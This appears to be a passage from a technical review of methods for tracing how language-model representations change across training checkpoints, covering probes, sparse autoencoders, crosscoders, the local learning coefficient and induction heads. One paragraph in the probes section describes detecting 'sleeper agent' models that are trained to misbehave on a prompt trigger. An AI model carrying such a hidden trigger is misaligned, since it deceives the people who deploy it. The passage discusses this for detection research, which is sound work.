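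Reporting cosine similarity alongside CKA can distinguish a change of coordinates from a change in how the inputs relate to one another. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both scores. Cosine similarity compares each token's vector at one checkpoint directly with its vector at the other. A pure rotation lowers cosine similarity but leaves CKA at 1. Neither score identifies what changed. CKA summarises the whole layer and "does not by itself identify which specific features are shared" (*Unraveling Syntax*, 2025).

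### Probes

A linear probe tracks one named property across checkpoints, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint shows when the property can be decoded, while fitting it once and holding it fixed shows when the model's encoding of the property changes. If fine-tuning rotates the relevant direction by an angle $\theta$, the signal that the fixed probe picks up is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A rotation of 60 degrees therefore halves the signal, though a refitted probe might lose nothing.

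Running both takes little compute, and a growing gap between the two curves suggests that the direction is moving. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector used the difference in average activations between contrasting prompts, and these prompts could be unrelated to the behaviour it was meant to catch. It still separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 100% is perfect. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups lying so far apart that many directions could separate them. A fixed probe could therefore stay accurate throughout a fine-tuning run even if the direction that best represents the property had moved a long way.

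A refitted probe has a different weakness because it may learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. They give each word an arbitrary label, the same at every occurrence, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

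The control also has to be refitted at every checkpoint. Suppose that over a fine-tuning run a probe for plural subjects improves from 80% to 90%, while accuracy on the control rises from 50% to 65%. Selectivity, the gap between the two, has fallen from 30 points to 25 even though the probe improved. Individual words may have become easier to tell apart, which would help both probes. Selectivity can't show whether the model uses the property.

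### The spectrum of the activations

Another option is to avoid matching directions at all and measure how many of them the model uses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran a set of $M$ texts through each checkpoint and took the last layer's vector at the final token of each text. The covariance matrix of these vectors has eigenvalues $\sigma_i$, which are the variances along its principal directions. With $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$,

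$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

RankMe is $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. Plotting RankMe across checkpoints shows when the representation spreads into more directions or contracts into fewer. Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose and fell during pretraining while the loss decreased steadily. They also compared the released stages of Tülu 3.1, but this comparison can show only the stage in which a change happened, not when it happened within that stage.

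RankMe depends only on the eigenvalues, so it stays the same if the model replaces one direction with another of equal variance. In the two-column example above, it is 1.06 both before and after the change. It also can't exceed the number of texts $M$, so $M$ must be large and the same at every checkpoint.

One of Li and colleagues' own tests suggests that this emphasis on variance is a serious limitation. They removed the ten highest-variance directions from the final representations of six models and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1B scored 0.849 without those directions and 0.838 intact. With only those ten directions, it scored 0.225, about the score expected from guessing among four options. The other five models showed the same pattern. Performance on this task therefore did not depend on the directions that dominate CKA and strongly influence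 RankMe, and fine-tuning could improve a model's answers while barely changing either score.

### A frozen dictionary

An SAE splits an activation vector $x$ into parts small enough to track one at a time. It approximates $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions (the columns of the decoder), $b$ is a constant vector and only a few of the activations $f_i(x)$ are nonzero for any input. Researchers often call these learned features latents. The simplest way to follow fine-tuning is to train an SAE on the starting model, freeze it and apply it to every later checkpoint.

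*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model, and Google's SAEs for it. Chopra fine-tuned the model separately on four tasks. On the three longer ones, he paused after every 400 training examples to rerun the same 100 test examples. These are the results for layer 22 of 26 on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Both columns give cosine similarity with the model before fine-tuning.

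| Training examples | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the representation while the activations as a whole look undisturbed. The contrast is real but easy to overstate. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, which isn't negligible. Chopra also did not centre the activations, so anything that all tokens have in common pushes the raw score towards 1. The SAE sets a latent to zero when its input falls below a threshold, so a small movement near the threshold can switch the latent off completely. It would help to compare the drop in latent similarity with the drop caused by adding random noise of the same size to the original activations. Without that baseline, the right-hand column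 is good evidence that the activations keep moving but a poor measure of how much meaning has changed.

A frozen dictionary also has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates, so the feature will appear as reconstruction error or as scattered activity across old latents. Barez and colleagues describe a staged approach by Bricken and colleagues that partly addresses this problem. Bricken and colleagues continue training the original SAE on the original model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only at the last stage probably came from fine-tuning, since neither the new data nor the new weights produced it alone.

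### Refitting and matching

The alternative is to train a new SAE at each checkpoint and then match the latents between checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models at seven checkpoints. To match latents by what they respond to, they computed the correlation $r$ between the activations of each pair of latents from consecutive checkpoints across 20,000 token positions. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and accepted only pairs with $r$ of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched latent at the later checkpoint as born and an unmatched latent at the earlier checkpoint as dead.

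Matching by firing pattern avoids the correspondence problem, because rotating the activations does not change which tokens a feature responds to. The births and deaths it records are less reliable, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn different latents, which the matching procedure would record as births and deaths even though the model had not changed. The same happens when a later SAE splits one broad latent into two narrow ones, because the algorithm can match only one of them. A researcher can estimate the background rate of such mismatches by training two SAEs at a single checkpoint and matching them to each other. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with independent initialisations as a robustness check.

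The cutoff makes the results depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. A feature that changes slowly may match from each checkpoint to the next when they are close together, but fail to match when they are far apart. Its chain of matches can also end at a latent that has little in common with the first.

Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns settled well before decoder directions did. The result for firing patterns is firmer, because a gradual rotation of the whole activation space over training would make every decoder direction seem to settle late, even if the features kept the same positions relative to one another. Aligning the two checkpoints with the best-fitting rotation before comparing directions would show whether the features moved relative to one another or only rotated together.

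Barez and colleagues mention a compromise called SAE-Track, in which each checkpoint's SAE is initialised with the previous checkpoint's SAE weights. Latents then correspond across checkpoints without a matching step, but the SAE may be slow to lose old features.

### Crosscoders and false new features

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. In the version that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained on checkpoints from pretraining, each checkpoint $c$ has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share the activations $f$:

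$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}} f + b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error at all checkpoints plus a sparsity penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. Latent $i$ therefore has one vector per checkpoint, $d_i^{c}$, and the usual way to decide where it belongs is to compare their lengths:

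$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{c_2}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{c_1}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{c_2}\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that only the later checkpoint has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the earlier one has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do.

Applied to a base model and its fine-tuned version, this ratio gives a list of features that seem new in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that much of this list can be an artefact of the sparsity penalty. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and identified two ways in which a concept that both models have can look exclusive to the chat model.

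They call one of these complete shrinkage. In a simplified case with a single latent, suppose a concept is present with strength $a$ in one of the models, and training sets the decoder length $w$ to minimise $(a-w)^2 + \lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at $w = \max(0,\, a - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, and the same concept at strength 0.15 in the base model gets a length of 0. The ratio is then exactly 1, although the base model already had the concept.

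The other is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has two decoder vectors, or with two latents that have one vector each. The penalty is the same either way because it adds up the vectors' lengths. If the crosscoder uses two latents, one feature seems to have vanished and another seems to have appeared. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

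To find the false cases, they took each supposedly chat-only latent and asked what multiple $\beta$ of it best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ is the base model's activation. They divided this by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. When they applied the test separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part that it had missed, they could tell decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 latents that the standard crosscoder had marked as chat-only failed.

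They then switched to BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch and has no length penalty to push weak decoder vectors to zero. A decoupled pair now takes up two places where one would do. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the test. An intervention supported the result. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the sum and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. For the first nine tokens of an answer, adding the half of the latents with the most chat-specific length ratios closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking latents by the same ratio did not help identify the important ones.

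Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that now fires on different inputs. This is because each latent has only one set of activations for all the models, so it can't represent a concept whose firing pattern has changed. A chat-only latent is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that fine-tuning introduced the concept, which can be tested by looking for the same concept in the base model by other means.

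Bayazit and colleagues rely less on decoder lengths. They estimate how much each latent contributes to correct answers at each checkpoint and compare the contributions to find when a feature starts to matter for a task. Their score is a ratio, so contributions of 0.001 and 0.003 get the same score as 0.1 and 0.3, and they limit the analysis to the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They choose the checkpoints beforehand by looking for jumps in accuracy and in activation similarity, so they can miss features that appeared and disappeared between the chosen checkpoints.

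### Circuit discovery at every checkpoint

Heads and MLPs are easier to follow than directions, because the third head in layer 5 is the same block of weights at every checkpoint of a run. What has to be re-established each time is what it does. Bayazit and colleagues use the standard quantity for this, the indirect effect. They take prompts with one correct and one wrong continuation and define

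$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong}\mid x) - \log p(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

The indirect effect of a component is the change in $m$ when researchers delete its output or replace it with its output on another prompt. A positive value means that the component was helping. In circuit discovery, researchers measure this effect for many components, or for the connections between them, keep those above a threshold and check that these can do the task with everything else disabled. Repeating this at each checkpoint shows the step at which a component joins the circuit and the step after which membership stops changing.

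Both dates depend on the threshold. If it is 0.10, a component whose effect rises gradually from 0.09 to 0.11 appears to join the circuit suddenly. The total effect also grows as the model gets better at the task. A head with an effect of 0.2 accounts for half of a total of 0.4, whereas a head with an effect of 0.5 accounts for a tenth of a total of 5, so a fixed threshold would show the circuit expanding even if every component's share stayed the same. Early in a run, when the model is close to guessing, there may be no behaviour to explain, and the procedure will then return a circuit based on noise.

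Redundancy is harder to correct for. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers often process the same information in several places, and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. If either of two heads can take over when the researcher deletes the other, the measured effect of each is small, and the circuit may seem to form only when one of them can no longer compensate.

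### The local learning coefficient

All the measures so far use activations or outputs. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is based on the shape of the loss around the current weights, so it doesn't require matching directions or guessing which structure will appear. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the LLC to divide training runs into stages.

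Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss $\ell$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume behaves like

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, $\lambda = 1/2$. If it is $w_1^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda = 1/4$. A low LLC therefore means that the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss. Counting flat directions with the Hessian would not separate $w_1^4$ from a loss that is flat everywhere, because the second derivative at zero is zero in both cases.

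Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Starting at the checkpoint $w^*$, they take many small noisy gradient steps, with a spring-like term that pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and record the loss along the way. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $\ell_n$ is the loss measured on them and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If the surroundings are flat, the sampler easily finds weights about as good as $w^*$, and the estimate is low. After doing this at each checkpoint, they lightly smooth the curve and place stage boundaries where it levels off. For a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages, most of which coincided with recognisable changes in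 what the model computed.

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the spring was strong enough, but the sampler's settings then affect the estimate and have to be the same at every checkpoint. The problem is likely to be worse at the start of fine-tuning, when the weights are far from any minimum of the new loss. The sampler may move downhill, and if the average loss it finds is below $\ell_n(w^*)$, the formula gives a negative estimate, even though a true LLC cannot be negative. With LoRA, the matrix $B$ is zero at step 0, so changing $A$ has no effect on the loss, and the estimate could rise as soon as $B$ moves, whether or not the model has formed any new structure.

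A single LLC for the whole network gives little information about where a change happened. Barez and colleagues describe two refinements by Wang and colleagues. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights during sampling, such as those of a single attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code, which indicates what a component specialises in. In a two-layer model, the LLC curves for individual heads separated during training into groups that matched the heads' functions, without anyone having to specify them in advance.

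This level of detail takes a lot of computation because every estimate needs its own sampling run. Following 16 heads over 100 checkpoints takes 1,600 runs, and adding a second type of text doubles that. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the refined versions only on toy models. They add that the evidence for LLC-based detection is largely retrospective, because researchers match a stage boundary to a known event after training has finished.

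### The gap between saves

These measures can only show that a change happened between one checkpoint and the next, so they cannot show which of two structures formed first if both formed in the same interval.

The studies above show that much of the change can happen before the first measurement after training starts. Stecher and colleagues had no SAE between steps 0 and 1,000, although Pythia has ten checkpoints in that interval, so they can date the appearance of many features only to the first thousand steps. In Chopra's MultiNLI run, nearly three-fifths of the total fall in latent similarity had happened by the first measurement, at 400 examples.

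Fine-tuning runs are short, so they need frequent checkpoints early on. For a run of 2,000 steps, saving at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and then at the end, produces 13 checkpoints. These would locate a change at step 30 between steps 16 and 32, while 13 evenly spaced checkpoints would locate it only between steps 0 and 167. The doubling schedule is much less precise late in the run, where its last gap is 976 steps, so it makes sense to add regular saves once the gaps become too wide.

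Storage is a good reason to save few checkpoints when all the weights change, since each copy of a model with a billion parameters takes about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight. It is a much weaker reason with LoRA. Adapting two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices in each of 16 layers at rank 8 trains about a million parameters, or 2 MB per checkpoint, so saving all 2,000 steps would take about 4 GB.

A researcher can also compute the measures during training and keep only the results, but then nobody can apply a new measure to the run later. If the developer has saved the optimiser's state and the order of the data, a researcher can go back to the last checkpoint before a transition and rerun that stretch, saving every step. In reinforcement learning the rerun must also reproduce the model's sampled answers, or the transition may fall at a different step.

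## How attention heads and features specialise during pretraining

Induction heads form early in pretraining, and researchers have timed their formation more closely than that of most other structures. Suppose a model has to predict the next token after A B C A B. An induction head raises the probability of C because C followed B earlier in the text. The model would have no reason to favour C if it relied only on how common each token is.

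The computation needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at C also records that B came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head matches the current token, B, against this information, places most of its attention on C and copies C towards the output. Unlike a memorised list of common phrases, the rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

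Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. They identified these heads by how they behave on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit. To measure the effect on the whole model, they used an in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context.

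In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. In geometric mean, a gap of 0.15 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.16 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, and a gap of 0.4 nats means about 1.49 times. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1% to 2% of the way through training. The total loss showed only a small bump.

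Individual tokens show more clearly what changed. Olsson and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after the window on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The later model was much better at completing "Dursleys", a name the paragraph repeats. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction would explain this new mistake, whereas a general improvement in language modelling would not.

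Induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but this timing is weaker evidence that they cause most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, and they point out that some other change could explain both events. For instance, the models might be learning to combine heads across layers, which would make induction and several other mechanisms possible. Barez and colleagues report that other attention heads acquire specialised functions in the same window. The model's ability to predict human reading times also peaks around then, and later declines even as its language modelling continues to improve.

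### Moving the transition with a smeared key

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An attention head normally compares its query with one key for each token. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position $j$ is a mixture of the usual key there and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

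Each head has its own trainable number $\alpha$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. Because the key now contains information about the previous token, a single head can perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never do to any great extent, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. Both results would be expected if induction heads account for most of the rise in in-context learning. If they were only one of several major causes, only part of the rise should have shifted.

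The smeared-key result is much better evidence than the coincidence in time, although smeared keys also make it easier to compute anything else that depends on two neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Other mechanisms may contribute in larger models or take over later. In small attention-only models (transformers without MLPs), deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They had no deletion results for their full-scale models.

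It is less clear whether the heads themselves form suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments, published by Singh and colleagues in 2024, in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and their total rose sharply even though no single head's contribution did. In such a case, the window accurately dates the change in the model's behaviour but not the formation of any particular head.

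### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Some induction heads later take on a different role. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

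To find the FV heads, they took prompts that demonstrate a task with ten worked examples and averaged each head's output over them, which gives $\bar a$. Next, they shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The score of a head $a$ is the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$ when $\bar a$ replaces the head's output on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$:

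$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector (FV) score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, since in most models FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as highly for FV score.

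This correlation makes deletion experiments harder to interpret. Deleting the best induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples, but some of those heads also had high FV scores. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top FV heads in models with more than a billion parameters, deleting induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as deleting random heads. Deleting FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

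Yin and Steinhardt's findings conflict with those of Olsson and colleagues largely because the two papers define "in-context learning" differently. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks demonstrated in the prompt, while Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that second measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads in their larger models, although the difference shrank with scale. The point in pretraining when this fall in loss appears therefore doesn't establish when a model becomes able to learn from examples.

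Induction heads appear well before FV heads. Many FV heads first specialise in induction, but their induction score falls as their FV score rises. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Olsson and colleagues had allowed for something like this, and considered their case stronger for the moment of transition than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the score stayed level.

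Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the FV mechanism easier to learn. The order of events can't establish this, since induction and FV scores are correlated and the same underlying property might make a head suitable for both. A better test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether FV heads still appear.

### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to identify five stages in the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model. The parts of the induction circuit form in different stages.

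| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Token positions begin to matter, and the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form in the first layer |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning improves |
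| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were close to those of a bigram table, which gives the probability of each next token from the current token alone. The loss against that table was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. This model had to learn much more than these simple statistics before it could use longer context.

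When the induction circuit forms depends on which part of it one measures. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would later form the circuit had already begun in LM2 to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream. No related change was yet measurable in the model's outputs or in the attention patterns that researchers usually use to recognise these heads. The two previous-token heads then developed over LM3 and LM4. The two induction heads formed in LM4, when in-context learning also improved.

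The LLC fell during LM3, which suggests that the model became simpler while building part of a new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why. The LLC declined for longer in their second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input. This model also kept reorganising after it acquired in-context learning, which happened between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it continued to improve on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero.

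The stage boundaries are fairly consistent across random seeds, but they are weaker evidence that the LLC detects every important change. Hoogland and colleagues chose their other measures with the induction circuit already in mind, and they say that smaller changes may not affect the LLC enough to create a boundary. They also haven't shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

Evidence from larger models supports the early part of the sequence. Barez and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues followed a million held-out tokens through five pretraining runs. The models learned frequent tokens, and tokens in short, frequent contexts, sooner than others. They also produced short repetitive phrases before longer coherent text.

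### How identical heads come to differ

Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's function unchanged, so the architecture alone cannot determine which of them will become an induction head. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang and colleagues measured when heads diverge during training, using the same kind of two-layer model as Hoogland and colleagues.

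The heads' LLC curves were similar at first but later separated by function. Barez and colleagues report that heads with a low LLC tended to follow simple algorithms, such as induction or matching an opening bracket to its closing one. Heads with a high LLC tended to memorise more multigrams, which are common sequences whose tokens may have other tokens between them, such as "neither" followed some words later by "nor".

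The comparison revealed a multigram circuit that nobody had described before. A search with induction scores would probably have missed it, because those scores only measure how well a head does induction. The LLC curves only singled out the heads, so Wang and colleagues still had to work out what the heads did.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports that disturbing the weights of the multigram heads in one layer raised the loss on code much less than disturbing those of the induction heads. Induction heads copy from earlier in the text, which may matter so much for code because code repeats names that a programmer has just defined. The paper treats structure in the data as the leading hypothesis for why heads specialise. The result on code fits that hypothesis, but it shows which heads are useful for code, not whether code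 made them develop as they did. Testing that would require training the model on different data.

### From token detectors to grammatical features

Features also specialise. Those that respond to particular tokens and surface statistics generally form first, and more abstract ones, such as semantic features and features shared between languages, form later. Barez and colleagues draw this conclusion from two studies, including *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026), a crosscoder study by Ge and colleagues.

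Bayazit and colleagues give dated examples from crosscoders they trained on the middle layer of three models, each with about a billion parameters. They used four checkpoints per model and dated them by the amount of text the model had seen.

| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
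| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Their main test was subject–verb agreement, in which the model should prefer the correct verb form to an incorrect one. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion. This period overlaps with the one in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models, but the models and measures differ, so the overlap does not show that the two changes are connected.

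At 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, the features that contributed to agreement included detectors for particular fragments of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". The checkpoint at 4 billion also had a feature for plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". A feature for prepositions contributed almost exclusively at 286 billion. Accuracy had been level since 4 billion tokens, so it would not reveal these later changes. In OLMo-1B's longer run, accuracy likewise mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

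In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, the checkpoint at 6 billion tokens had separate features for individual languages, including one for the main verb in English. Later checkpoints had more features shared by several languages. The overlap between the ten most important features in each of English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its earlier level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share concerned punctuation and brackets.

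The overall trend is more reliable than the point at which any single feature appears. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret and that labelling them involves judgement, which could make the early model look cruder than it is. They also used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the answers, which does not guarantee a causal effect. They studied only the middle layer, so a grammatical feature that seems to appear at 4 billion tokens may have existed earlier in another layer.

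### Which features survive

Most features that exist early in pretraining do not last. Stecher and colleagues matched sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M across checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Features appeared, disappeared and changed roughly 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) than afterwards.

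The uneven spacing of the checkpoints may account for part of that difference. Suppose that imperfect matching adds 900 false births to every comparison between checkpoints. That is 0.9 per step over the first 1,000 steps, 0.1 over the next 9,000 and 0.0225 over an interval of 40,000. False births per step would fall by a factor of 9 and eventually 40, so the measured rate would fall even if the true rate had not changed. Features that appear and vanish between two distant checkpoints also go uncounted, which lowers the later rates further. The early burst is probably real, since a network has to build most of its structure at some point, but its size is uncertain.

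To compare survival rates within a single period, Stecher and colleagues ranked the features present at step 1,000 by how evenly they fired across many tokens, then recorded how many could be followed to the end of training.

| Model | Broadest quarter of features | Narrowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% survived | 0.6% survived |
| Pythia-410M | 38% survived | 0.4% survived |

Broad features survived far more often in both models. Part of the gap may come from the matching procedure, because a feature that fires on only a few of the 20,000 sampled positions can lose its match when a handful of activations change.

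They then picked out "persistent carriers", features that remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. At step 1,000, 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one were already present, although the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. About a third had been weakly active at step 0, before any training. The definition favours early features because a feature that first appeared after step 40,000 could not be stable in four checkpoints. The result therefore cannot show that important features rarely form late.

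Deleting all the carriers at once raised the loss by 0.90 nats in the smaller model. Deleting a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 nats, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. Persistent features therefore seem to matter more to the model's performance, but they are not necessarily the features that interest people. In the smaller model, almost all of the increase came from 19 carriers that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Deleting the other 32, which had clearer linguistic meanings, had no measurable effect.

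The late changes in feature directions also affect the loss. When Stecher and colleagues put the carriers' decoder directions from step 1,000 into the smaller model's final SAEs, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they deleted the carriers. They conclude that training after step 1,000 mostly adjusts directions. But a rotation of the whole activation space would have the same effect.

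### What persists when the components change

A 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, summarised by Barez and colleagues, found that an algorithm can persist in a model even when the heads that carry it out change. Researchers who define a circuit as a list of heads would see a new circuit after such a change, while those who define it as the computation would see the same one. During fine-tuning, a head could likewise lose its role without the model losing the algorithm.

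According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages in training runs with different random seeds, and that representations developed consistently, although some runs differed substantially. The stage at which an ability or representation develops in one run is therefore a reasonable first guess for another run of the same training recipe, but not a reliable one.

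Researchers dated most of these changes in hindsight, including the LLC stages. Stecher and colleagues came closer to prediction. Using only measurements from step 1,000, their classifier ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time, but they had to train it on the outcomes of finished runs. Of the 37 features it ranked highest in the smaller model, only four were carriers, though this is about nine times the rate expected by chance. They also predict that fine-tuning will rotate features' directions without changing their firing patterns, but they did not test this.

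## When layers take on different roles

Whole layers also specialise. All the layers of a transformer have the same form, but removing one from a trained model can ruin the model's ability to do mathematics, while removing the next does little harm. A layer's role is the part of the computation it performs. Researchers infer this role from four kinds of evidence, which can support different conclusions about the same layer.

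| Evidence | Typical test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What one can read from the layer | Train a probe on its output | The information may come from an earlier layer |
| How far its weights moved | Subtract the old weights from the new ones | A small change may matter more than a large one |
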